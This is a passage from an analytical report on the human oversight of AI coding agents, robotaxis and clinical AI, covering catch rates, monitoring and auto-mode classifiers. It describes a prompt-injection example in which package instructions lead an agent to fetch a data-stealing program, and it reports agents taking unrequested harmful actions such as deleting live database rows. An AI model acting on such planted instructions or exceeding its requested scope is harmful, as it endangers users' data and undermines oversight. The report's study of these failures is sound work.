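People supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.)

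Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In the terms used earlier, they have gone from reviewers to continuous watchers. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users who approve each action can also correct the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it.

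Users' reasons for interrupting also give little sign that they are catching dangerous actions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, but nobody knows how many of those turns contained something they should have stopped.

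Falling intervention rates are easier to interpret when someone also measures results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The fall is consistent with an agent that needed less help, though the staff could also have become less watchful. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate is not an independent measurement.

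The agent stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users can help when the agent asks, but they get no warning when it is confidently wrong.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. At a severity of 7 or more out of 10, which includes deleting rows from a live company database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

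Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers work with real consequences, but users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, in which case their sessions would contain more harm even if manual approval worked better.

The percentages also leave out unflagged sessions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 100 manual sessions, about 6 of them with severe unrequested harm, and 300 auto mode sessions, about 7 of them with such harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall, although its rate among flagged sessions is less than half as high. Nothing suggests that the true flagging rates are like these, but without the true rates, the 6.3% and the 2.4% can't be converted into rates of harm for all sessions.

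The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and the grading depends on a model's judgment of what the user wanted. The result is consistent with the experiment and makes it less likely that auto mode is much worse than manual approval, but it doesn't show that auto mode causes less than half as much harm.

### The change of default

After the default changed in August, enterprise customers and those using the agent through cloud providers still had to turn auto mode on, which gave their administrators time to review it. On October 22, Anthropic said it would extend the default the following week to new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

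For users who read every prompt carefully, auto mode replaces the human fallback with a classifier. For those who had been bypassing prompts, it adds a check. It also ignores approval rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. The average effect depends on how many users were really checking prompts. This is a reason to compare an automated check with the supervision that people actually provide, since careful review of permission prompts may be rare.

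Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is a better solution than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

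Willison's example was a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running a test. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and a person shown the same command would probably approve it too. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. Such limits don't depend on anyone recognizing a bad command, though they also restrict what the agent can usefully do.

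Other companies have moved in the same direction. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with its own automated reviewer, reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it examines. The agent can often find another way to proceed, so only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all. The people still in the loop now mostly handle the rare hard cases.

### Experiments with more frequent errors

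Three other experiments from 2026 found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another group saw only ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones, because a model had allowed the other eight.

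In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained a defect that the checks didn't detect.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with an agent that answers questions by using a web browser. In the last study, 12 employees of a technology company used a record of the agent's actions to judge whether its answers were right.

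| Experiment | How common the errors were | Share of errors that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: dangerous commands | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Yan: unrequested actions, person sees every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Yan: unrequested actions, model chooses what the person sees | 7 of 10 actions | 54% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: hidden defects in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
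| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: wrong answers | 4 of 8 answers | 54% |

People may be more careful when errors are common, but the experiments also differ in other ways that could explain their results. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, while a shell command can be hard to read. The other two studies made checking the agent's work a central part of the task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. Within Yan's experiment, people who saw mostly unrequested actions did no better than those who saw mostly legitimate ones. Companies that expect users to review well once a classifier sends them only the suspicious cases may therefore be wrong.

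Yan's figures also depend on what counts as an error. Of the people shown every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call raises the group's catch rate from 60% to 68%. The same people refused about 6% of the actions the task required and made roughly one needless refusal for every six justified ones. That ratio would be worse in real use, where unrequested actions are probably far rarer.

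A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask first. Participants blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose to have the assistant ask in 81% of the rules, and when it asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. A person had explicitly approved 90% of the unrequested actions that went ahead. So rules set in advance protect people only if they are willing to forbid something.

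### Why careful people miss defects

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40, and produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. They recognized the defect in 30 of those 35 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more in other ways, for a total of 28.

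Most of the misses therefore happened because people ran the wrong checks. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task might not.

A log of how much each reviewer checked would have given few warning signs of a missed defect, and asking reviewers how confident they were would have helped little more. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect and gave a rating. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though the repair itself may account for part of the difference.

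The participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing which of their earlier solutions were wrong. Unlike the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment, they received quick, clear feedback. They may also have learned to suspect a trick, which wouldn't help for long in a job where most code is correct.

Such suspicion may fade quickly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and the hidden defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

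Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's worry about automation, since a person who lets an agent write all the code gets little of the practice needed to check it.

Better displays might help people find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first tried three ways of summarizing their agent's work. People identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so question difficulty may explain part of the gap.

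They then built a new display around the list of requirements and compared it with the original record of the agent's steps. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the detailed results imply that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. People identified 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but it also left them more confident when they missed one, at an average of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. With only 12 participants, a modest improvement in catching errors could easily have gone unnoticed. Even so, a company that judged the new display by its users' speed and confidence would have overestimated how much it improved their reviewing.

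### Reviewing plans

A plan gives the user one decision to consider instead of many to click through. It also often reveals the problems that users most commonly intervene to correct. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they intervene. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% cited the agent being about to run a risky or destructive command.

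*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which users helped repair flawed plans but could make good ones worse. Their involvement didn't significantly improve how well their trust matched the quality of the agent's work. As with clinicians who reject correct advice, the value of reviewing a plan depends on how often the original is wrong. Users who changed 39% of an excellent planner's proposals might do more harm than good.

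An agent can also carry out a sound plan incorrectly. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of the three summaries, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In an earlier study, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, it couldn't find the children's price and guessed one. Only three of the users noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The overall approach was sensible, and no plan would have included the detail that the agent got wrong.

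### Code review as a fallback

At most companies, a developer submits a software change as a pull request before it takes effect, and a colleague usually reviews it. Code review can catch a defect that the agent's user missed, but it comes too late to stop a command that has already deleted data or sent a password to a stranger, and such a command may leave no trace in the code.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't,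 at 70% compared with 43%. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many stories they hear and how many prompts they approve. These are people's descriptions of their own habits, which may be inaccurate.

Volume is also a problem in code review, where 69% of the developers agreed that reviewing line by line can't keep up with the code agents produce. One response is to rely on tests, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) found developers treating test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Relying on tests failed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment because every hidden defect passed the supplied checks.

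The best large-scale record comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

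| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Given the growth in volume, people commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Nobody at the company had to decide in June 2025 that people would stop looking at a third of its new code. Much of this happened because the amount of new code grew faster than the time available to read it, although the company also began sending some code changes through automated approval late in the period.

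Quality didn't visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught. The human reviews the company lost may also have been catching few serious defects, since many were approvals without comment. Or defects may have increased but not yet caused enough trouble for anyone to reverse the changes.

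He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A catch rate for either kind of reviewer can't be calculated from the records, because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. A company in this position could estimate that number by having experienced developers closely examine a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed. It could also plant known defects in some pull requests to compare what human and automated reviewers catch, then remove any that remained before the code went live.

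## Records from vehicles with and without a person aboard

Because crashes can't be staged safely in city traffic, developers of self-driving cars can use counterfactual simulation to estimate what their safety drivers catch. The clearest early example is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The paper lists every contact between a Waymo car and anything else during 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, and during 65,000 driverless miles there in 2019 and 2020. It also lists every contact that, according to simulation, would probably have happened if the safety driver hadn't taken over.

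### How Waymo estimated what its drivers prevented

Each simulation starts when the driver takes over. Waymo gave its driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from that moment, and let it drive a simulated car for the next few seconds. Waymo used the software version that was running on the road at the time. A newer version had been developed using incidents from 2019, so it would have made that year's car look safer than it was.

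Next, they checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded path of another road user. An overlap doesn't prove that the two would have collided, because the other road user was reacting to what the real car did. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and keeps up speed. The driver behind has no reason to brake, so in the simulation, where the Waymo slows down, the recorded car runs into it. If the Waymo had really slowed, the driver behind would probably have braked too.

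Where the simulated car's path overlapped another road user's recorded path, Waymo replaced the recorded path with a model of how people react, calibrated on real crashes and near-crashes. The model included a response time and limits on how hard the person could brake or swerve. If the two still collided, Waymo estimated the likely injuries from the speed and angle of the impact.

Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, and the simulations added 27 that drivers had prevented. In two of the 20, the driver had taken over and made the contact milder without avoiding it. Schwall and colleagues counted those two by their simulated outcome, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts:

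| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches a stopped Waymo | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reverses into a Waymo | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

One of the actual contacts involved a driverless car, so 19 happened with a safety driver aboard. If all 19 were misses, the drivers caught 27 of 46, or 59%. But in 13 of the 19, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often while it was waiting at a light, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Leaving those out raises the catch rate to 27 of 33, or 82%. Some of the remaining six were no easier to prevent, such as a collision with a car that ran a red light at 36 miles per hour, so the true rate could be above 90%.

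The number of catches is uncertain too. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, so the 29 simulated contacts came from at least 29,000 takeovers. If one in 1,000 of the takeovers that looked harmless would have ended in contact, for example because the other driver was looking at a phone, the safety drivers prevented about twice as many contacts as the simulations show. Some of the simulated contacts might also never have happened on the road. In one, the simulated Waymo stopped for a car coming the wrong way at night, but the car still hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo had assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to react.

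The estimate also covers only contacts, so it leaves out dangerous errors that didn't result in one. Nearly all the contacts began with another road user's mistake, so the drivers were often protecting the car from other people rather than from its own software. That matters less when deciding whether to remove the drivers, because a driverless car also has to cope with other people's mistakes.

Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a human fallback can work. Schwall and colleagues say that Waymo chose drivers with good records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. A catch rate of 82% or more in ordinary driving would be far better than the rates for clinicians or for people approving an agent's commands. But the estimate is Waymo's own and depends on its proprietary model of how people react.

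The simulations also predict how the car would do without a safety driver. With safety drivers aboard, there were 46 actual or simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, or 7.5 per million. At that rate, 65,000 driverless miles should produce about half a contact, and they produced one. This agrees with the prediction but hardly tests it, because one contact in so few miles is compatible with any true rate from 0.4 to 86 per million. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that even 6.1 million miles are too few to show how often severe crashes happen.

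### Why disengagement counts say little about safety

*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier criticism that the disengagement reports California used to require were inconsistent and that the definition of a disengagement was ambiguous. Studies of those reports have found rates from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile, a 15,000-fold range. Some of that range must reflect real differences between mature cars and early prototypes, but the counts can't show how much.

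Seegert and colleagues also tested a research vehicle on a suburban route with city streets, country roads and a stretch of highway. It drove 147 miles and had 30 disengagements, about one every five miles. An expert used the car's logs to assess the cause and severity of each one, which a simple count doesn't reflect. In two cases, the link between the software and the car failed mid-turn and nearly sent the car off the road. In others, the car had stopped safely behind a parked vehicle and couldn't find a way around it. In six cases (20%), the expert found nothing wrong with the car and attributed the takeover to an over-cautious driver.

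The 20% figure wouldn't apply to a mature robotaxi. As a car improves, fewer takeovers are necessary, and at Waymo in 2019 fewer than one in 1,000 takeovers prevented a contact. A company's takeover count can therefore come to measure mainly how cautious its drivers are.

### Tesla's robotaxis before and after

Comparing crash rates before and after a company removes the person aboard is another way to find out what that person contributed. Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and Tesla started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026.

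*By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January. For the driverless cars, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the company, reports 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September. Both counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The intervals below assume that crashes are independent and that their counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

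| | With a monitor, to mid-January 2026 | Driverless, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | about 800,000 | nearly 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 17.5 | 12 |
| 95% interval | 9.6 to 29.4 | 7.7 to 17.9 |

The driverless rate is about a third lower than the monitored rate, but chance could explain the difference. The data are compatible with a driverless rate from about a third of the monitored rate to about 1.4 times it.

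If nothing else changed when the monitors were removed, even the top of that range, a 40% increase in the crash rate, would mean that they had been stopping only about 30% of would-be crashes. If they had been stopping half, removing them would have doubled the crash rate.

The mileage figures are too weak to support that conclusion. The 800,000 miles is an extrapolation from about 700,000 paid miles through November. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, suggests that Tesla's paid miles include miles from its San Francisco Bay Area service, which still uses human drivers. If half the miles came from there, the crash rate in Austin would double to 35 per million. But paid miles leave out trips without a passenger, when at least seven of the 14 crashes happened, and adding those miles would lower the rate.

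Different figures reverse the result. Tesla said in July 2026 that customers had traveled 2.5 million miles, 380,000 of them without a monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with a monitor aboard, over the remaining 2.1 million miles or so. That is 9 crashes per million miles, fewer than the 12 for driverless cars. On these figures, the monitors could have stopped anywhere from none to 60% of would-be crashes.

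The crash counts are better supported than the mileage. Tesla at first redacted its descriptions of every crash, since NHTSA's rules allow a company to request confidentiality. In May 2026, it released descriptions of all 17 crashes it had reported through March. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces them. The first 14 match Gioino's count, and another crash from January may belong to the same period. Motorhead's count of three driverless crashes in May and three in June is consistent with individual reports from those months.

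### Who caused the crashes

*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) sorts the 17 crashes by cause. Other road users caused eight, for example by driving into a Tesla that had stopped at a red light. In seven, the car hit something while Tesla's software was driving. Remote drivers caused the other two.

Eight of the first 14 crashes weren't caused by other road users, which is 10 per million miles on the 800,000-mile estimate. A fair comparison would sort all 24 driverless crashes in the same way. In the six reports from May and June, another vehicle seems to have caused four of the crashes. In one, a car reversed into a parked Tesla in a Dallas alley, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15808*.

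Who was at fault also matters to Gioino's claim that the robotaxis crash four times as often as human drivers. The claim compares one robotaxi crash every 57,000 miles with Tesla's estimate that an average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles. But the robotaxi crashes include one in which a bicycle taxi clipped the mirror of a stopped car, which might never appear in statistics about ordinary drivers.

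The seven contacts made under the software's control are direct evidence of what monitors miss. With a monitor aboard, Teslas backed into a utility pole at 1 mph, clipped a parked tow truck at 4 mph, and drove into a metal chain at a parking lot entrance at 6 mph. A person watching closely could probably have stopped at least some of these. Others were harder to prevent, such as a collision with a dog that ran into the road. The seven contacts don't give a catch rate, because they leave out the failures that monitors caught.

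Some failures continued after the monitors stopped supervising. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that a Tesla turning into a parking lot in Dallas hit a metal chain in May 2026, eight months after the similar crash in Austin. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that Tesla's head of AI software said in July that the incidents reported in driverless operation involved others hitting stationary Teslas. The Dallas crash seems to be a minor counterexample.

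### What else changed when the monitors left

The two periods also differ in where the cars drove. The service started in Austin, and by July driverless rides were available in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. A company has good reason to remove monitors first where it trusts its cars most. Electrek noted in July that Tesla's cars weren't yet taking faster routes without someone aboard. Easier routes would make the driverless cars look safer than if they had driven the same routes as the monitored cars.

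Tesla also changed its software, and NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for the version involved in a crash. The vehicles changed too when Tesla added the Cybercab, a model designed as a robotaxi. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes four crashes of driverless Cybercabs and four of Cybercabs with a human supervisor, some of them in cities where Tesla offers no driverless rides. It is unclear which of these crashes Motorhead's totals include.

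NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has had the same requirements since June 16, 2025, just before the Austin service began, so the reporting rules didn't change during the service. Companies must report a crash if the driving system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused an injury or property damage above a set threshold, among other criteria. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the older rules had no damage threshold for minor crashes.

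The severity of injuries also doesn't show whether monitors catch failures. The most serious injury in the 17 crashes was to a safety monitor, who reported pain after an SUV hit the car from behind. A car without a monitor has one fewer person who could get hurt. In one report from September 2026, a Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole at 29 miles per hour, and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the federal data list this as a minor injury with hospitalization.

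Tesla could have learned much more by randomly assigning monitors to half its cars each week, with the same software and routes for all of them. A difference in crash rates would then have shown what the monitors contributed. Even without random assignment, publishing the miles driven with and without monitors, by city and software version, would allow a much better comparison.

### Waymo's driverless record

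Waymo has a much longer driverless record, which it compares with that of human drivers. Gioino reports that over 127 million miles, the company's cars had 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. By September 2026, Waymo claimed to have avoided 841 injuries over 271 million miles.

The comparison depends on a fair human benchmark. Schwall and colleagues explained in 2020 that Waymo can record every contact its cars make, while statistics on human drivers usually cover only crashes reported to the police or an insurer. NHTSA once estimated that 60% of crashes with only property damage are not reported to the police. Comparing all of Waymo's contacts with police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look more dangerous than they are. Differences in roads, traffic and weather can bias the result in either direction. In 2020, for example, Waymo's driverless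 cars in Phoenix stayed on roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less and didn't drive in heavy rain.

Crashes with injuries are better for comparison than minor contacts because fewer go unreported. Even a fairly bad benchmark would not explain the whole difference. If human drivers on the same roads had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo assumes, its cars would still have 60% fewer than the human drivers.

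A second objection is that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, so a robotaxi can beat it and still be worse than a careful driver. Outsiders also can't fully check Waymo's rates, because companies don't have to report their mileage. NHTSA (2026) analyzed 1,493 automated-vehicle crashes and identified which cars had a safety driver aboard, but without mileage the analysis can't show whether those cars were safer.

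Crash counts alone can be misleading. The trade site EVwire compared two Tesla reports from June 2026 with 46 monthly reports from Waymo and 22 that Waymo filed in July for more serious crashes. Waymo had nearly 3,900 vehicles, while data that Electrek cited in June show about 26 active Teslas in Texas. Tesla therefore filed more reports per car, though this doesn't account for how far each car drove.

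Unlike the Tesla comparison, the comparison with human drivers also does not measure the effect of removing the safety driver. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, Waymo's cars have 20 when they drive alone, and a safety driver would prevent half of those 20. Removing the safety driver then doubles the number of injury crashes, from 10 to 20, although the driverless cars still have only a fifth as many as human drivers. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis may reasonably care most about how driverless cars compare with human drivers, but an engineer who wants to know whether the safety drivers were still useful also needs the number of crashes with a safety driver aboard.

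### Who helps a car without a driver

Waymo would need about 91 remote assistants on duty for its nearly 3,900 vehicles to keep its earlier ratio of one for every 43 cars.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often remote staff help their vehicles. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Staffing levels give only a rough upper limit on how often this happens. If each answer took 30 seconds and all of Waymo's assistants on duty worked without a pause, each car could receive at most about three answers an hour.

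The Markey report treats frequent help from staff as a sign that the cars aren't truly autonomous. That is reasonable if the cars often get stuck, but requests may also be frequent because designers set a low threshold for requesting help. The number of requests would be more informative alongside figures on how often the staff give wrong advice.

The companies were more willing to disclose communication delays. Waymo's average one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas, who make up half of its remote workforce. May Mobility gave an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures.

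At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 7 feet in 150 milliseconds and 11 feet in 250. The extra 100 milliseconds matters little when a stopped car is waiting for advice, and people usually take far longer than that to understand a scene and answer. A queue like the one during the San Francisco blackout causes much longer delays than distance does. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard on what delay is dangerous for remote advice.

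Markey's office also objects that Waymo's overseas staff need only a local driver's license, not an American one. This is a plausible weakness, since road rules differ, but the report gives no error rates for overseas or American staff. Waymo could compare how often the two groups answer the same kinds of questions wrongly.

Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators have found at least one case in which a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

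### Crashes under Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 miles per hour. Motorhead counts five crashes under their control, three of them since Tesla began removing safety monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the remote driver took over. In July 2025, a remote driver drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Both cars had a safety monitor aboard who had asked for help, so in each case two people could have noticed the danger, and neither prevented the crash.

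The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, when a remote driver trying to get a car out of a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour. According to Electrek, this was the first time Tesla had entered a remote driver in the report's operator-type field. Until Tesla released its descriptions of the two earlier crashes, the public did not know that people had been driving, and an analyst who relied on the other fields would have blamed the software for both.

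Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is inevitable, because crash reports contain only crashes. Five crashes in 100 remote interventions would be alarming, but five in 100,000 might be better than leaving stuck cars in the road. Tesla won't disclose how often its remote staff intervene, so nobody outside the company can calculate the crash rate.

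Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. Waymo has a tool that lets trained staff move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, with the steering set to fixed angles, but the company told Markey in February that it had never used the tool outside training. Limiting remote driving in this way avoids crashes while a remote driver is in control, but a stuck car may have to wait in the road until someone arrives.

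## Records from clinical AI introduced in stages

In Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a physician must approve every AI prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so the pilot's records should show how often physicians stop a bad one. So far they show that physicians have stopped some, but nobody has looked for bad renewals that physicians approved.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Accounts differ on how many renewals physicians must check before the AI can issue any by itself. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterward, then 5–10% of renewals each month. But Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians must check the first 250 prescriptions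 in each drug class, and Deseret News (2026) reports that the pilot needs 250 in each of the nine classes to leave its first phase. The state seems to apply the stricter per-class rule, because the pilot was still in its first phase in August even though it had probably passed 250 patients by then.

If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals in each of nine classes, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.13% on the error rate for all 2,250 together. But the upper limit for any single class would be 1.2%, as in the Legion pilot. Some classes are also broad. The cardiovascular class includes both prescription fish oil and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that can itself cause dangerous ones. Physicians could check 250 cardiovascular renewals without seeing one for flecainide.

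The pilot is far from the required 2,250. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarizes company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the broadcaster KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count, reaching 2,250 at that pace would take nearly three years. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Unless demand grows, the state may have to relax the requirement or end the pilot before the AI has issued any renewals alone.

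Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives percentages for the first five months. Applied to 1,000 cases, they work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
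| Send to a physician | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Send to a physician | Physician thought this overcautious | 87 |

Doctronic reports 97% agreement because at least one physician agreed with 698 of the 720 recommended renewals. The first physician alone agreed with 655, or 91%. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. It also couldn't catch a bad renewal that the first physician had approved. The state could look for such errors by having other physicians review a random sample of the 655 without knowing the earlier decision.

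The October data include 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If these were among the renewals the AI completed, which numbered fewer than 600, both physicians saw a problem with at least 2% of them. If these were real errors, the rule of three no longer applies.

These 13 cases are the closest the pilot comes to counting the bad renewals that physicians caught. If the physicians caught half of the bad renewals, about the share of errors that clinicians caught in some of the planted-error experiments, they missed another 13.

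Most of these problems were probably not dangerous. Reviewing physicians who didn't accept a recommended renewal usually wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk".

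However, all these figures come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review that relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

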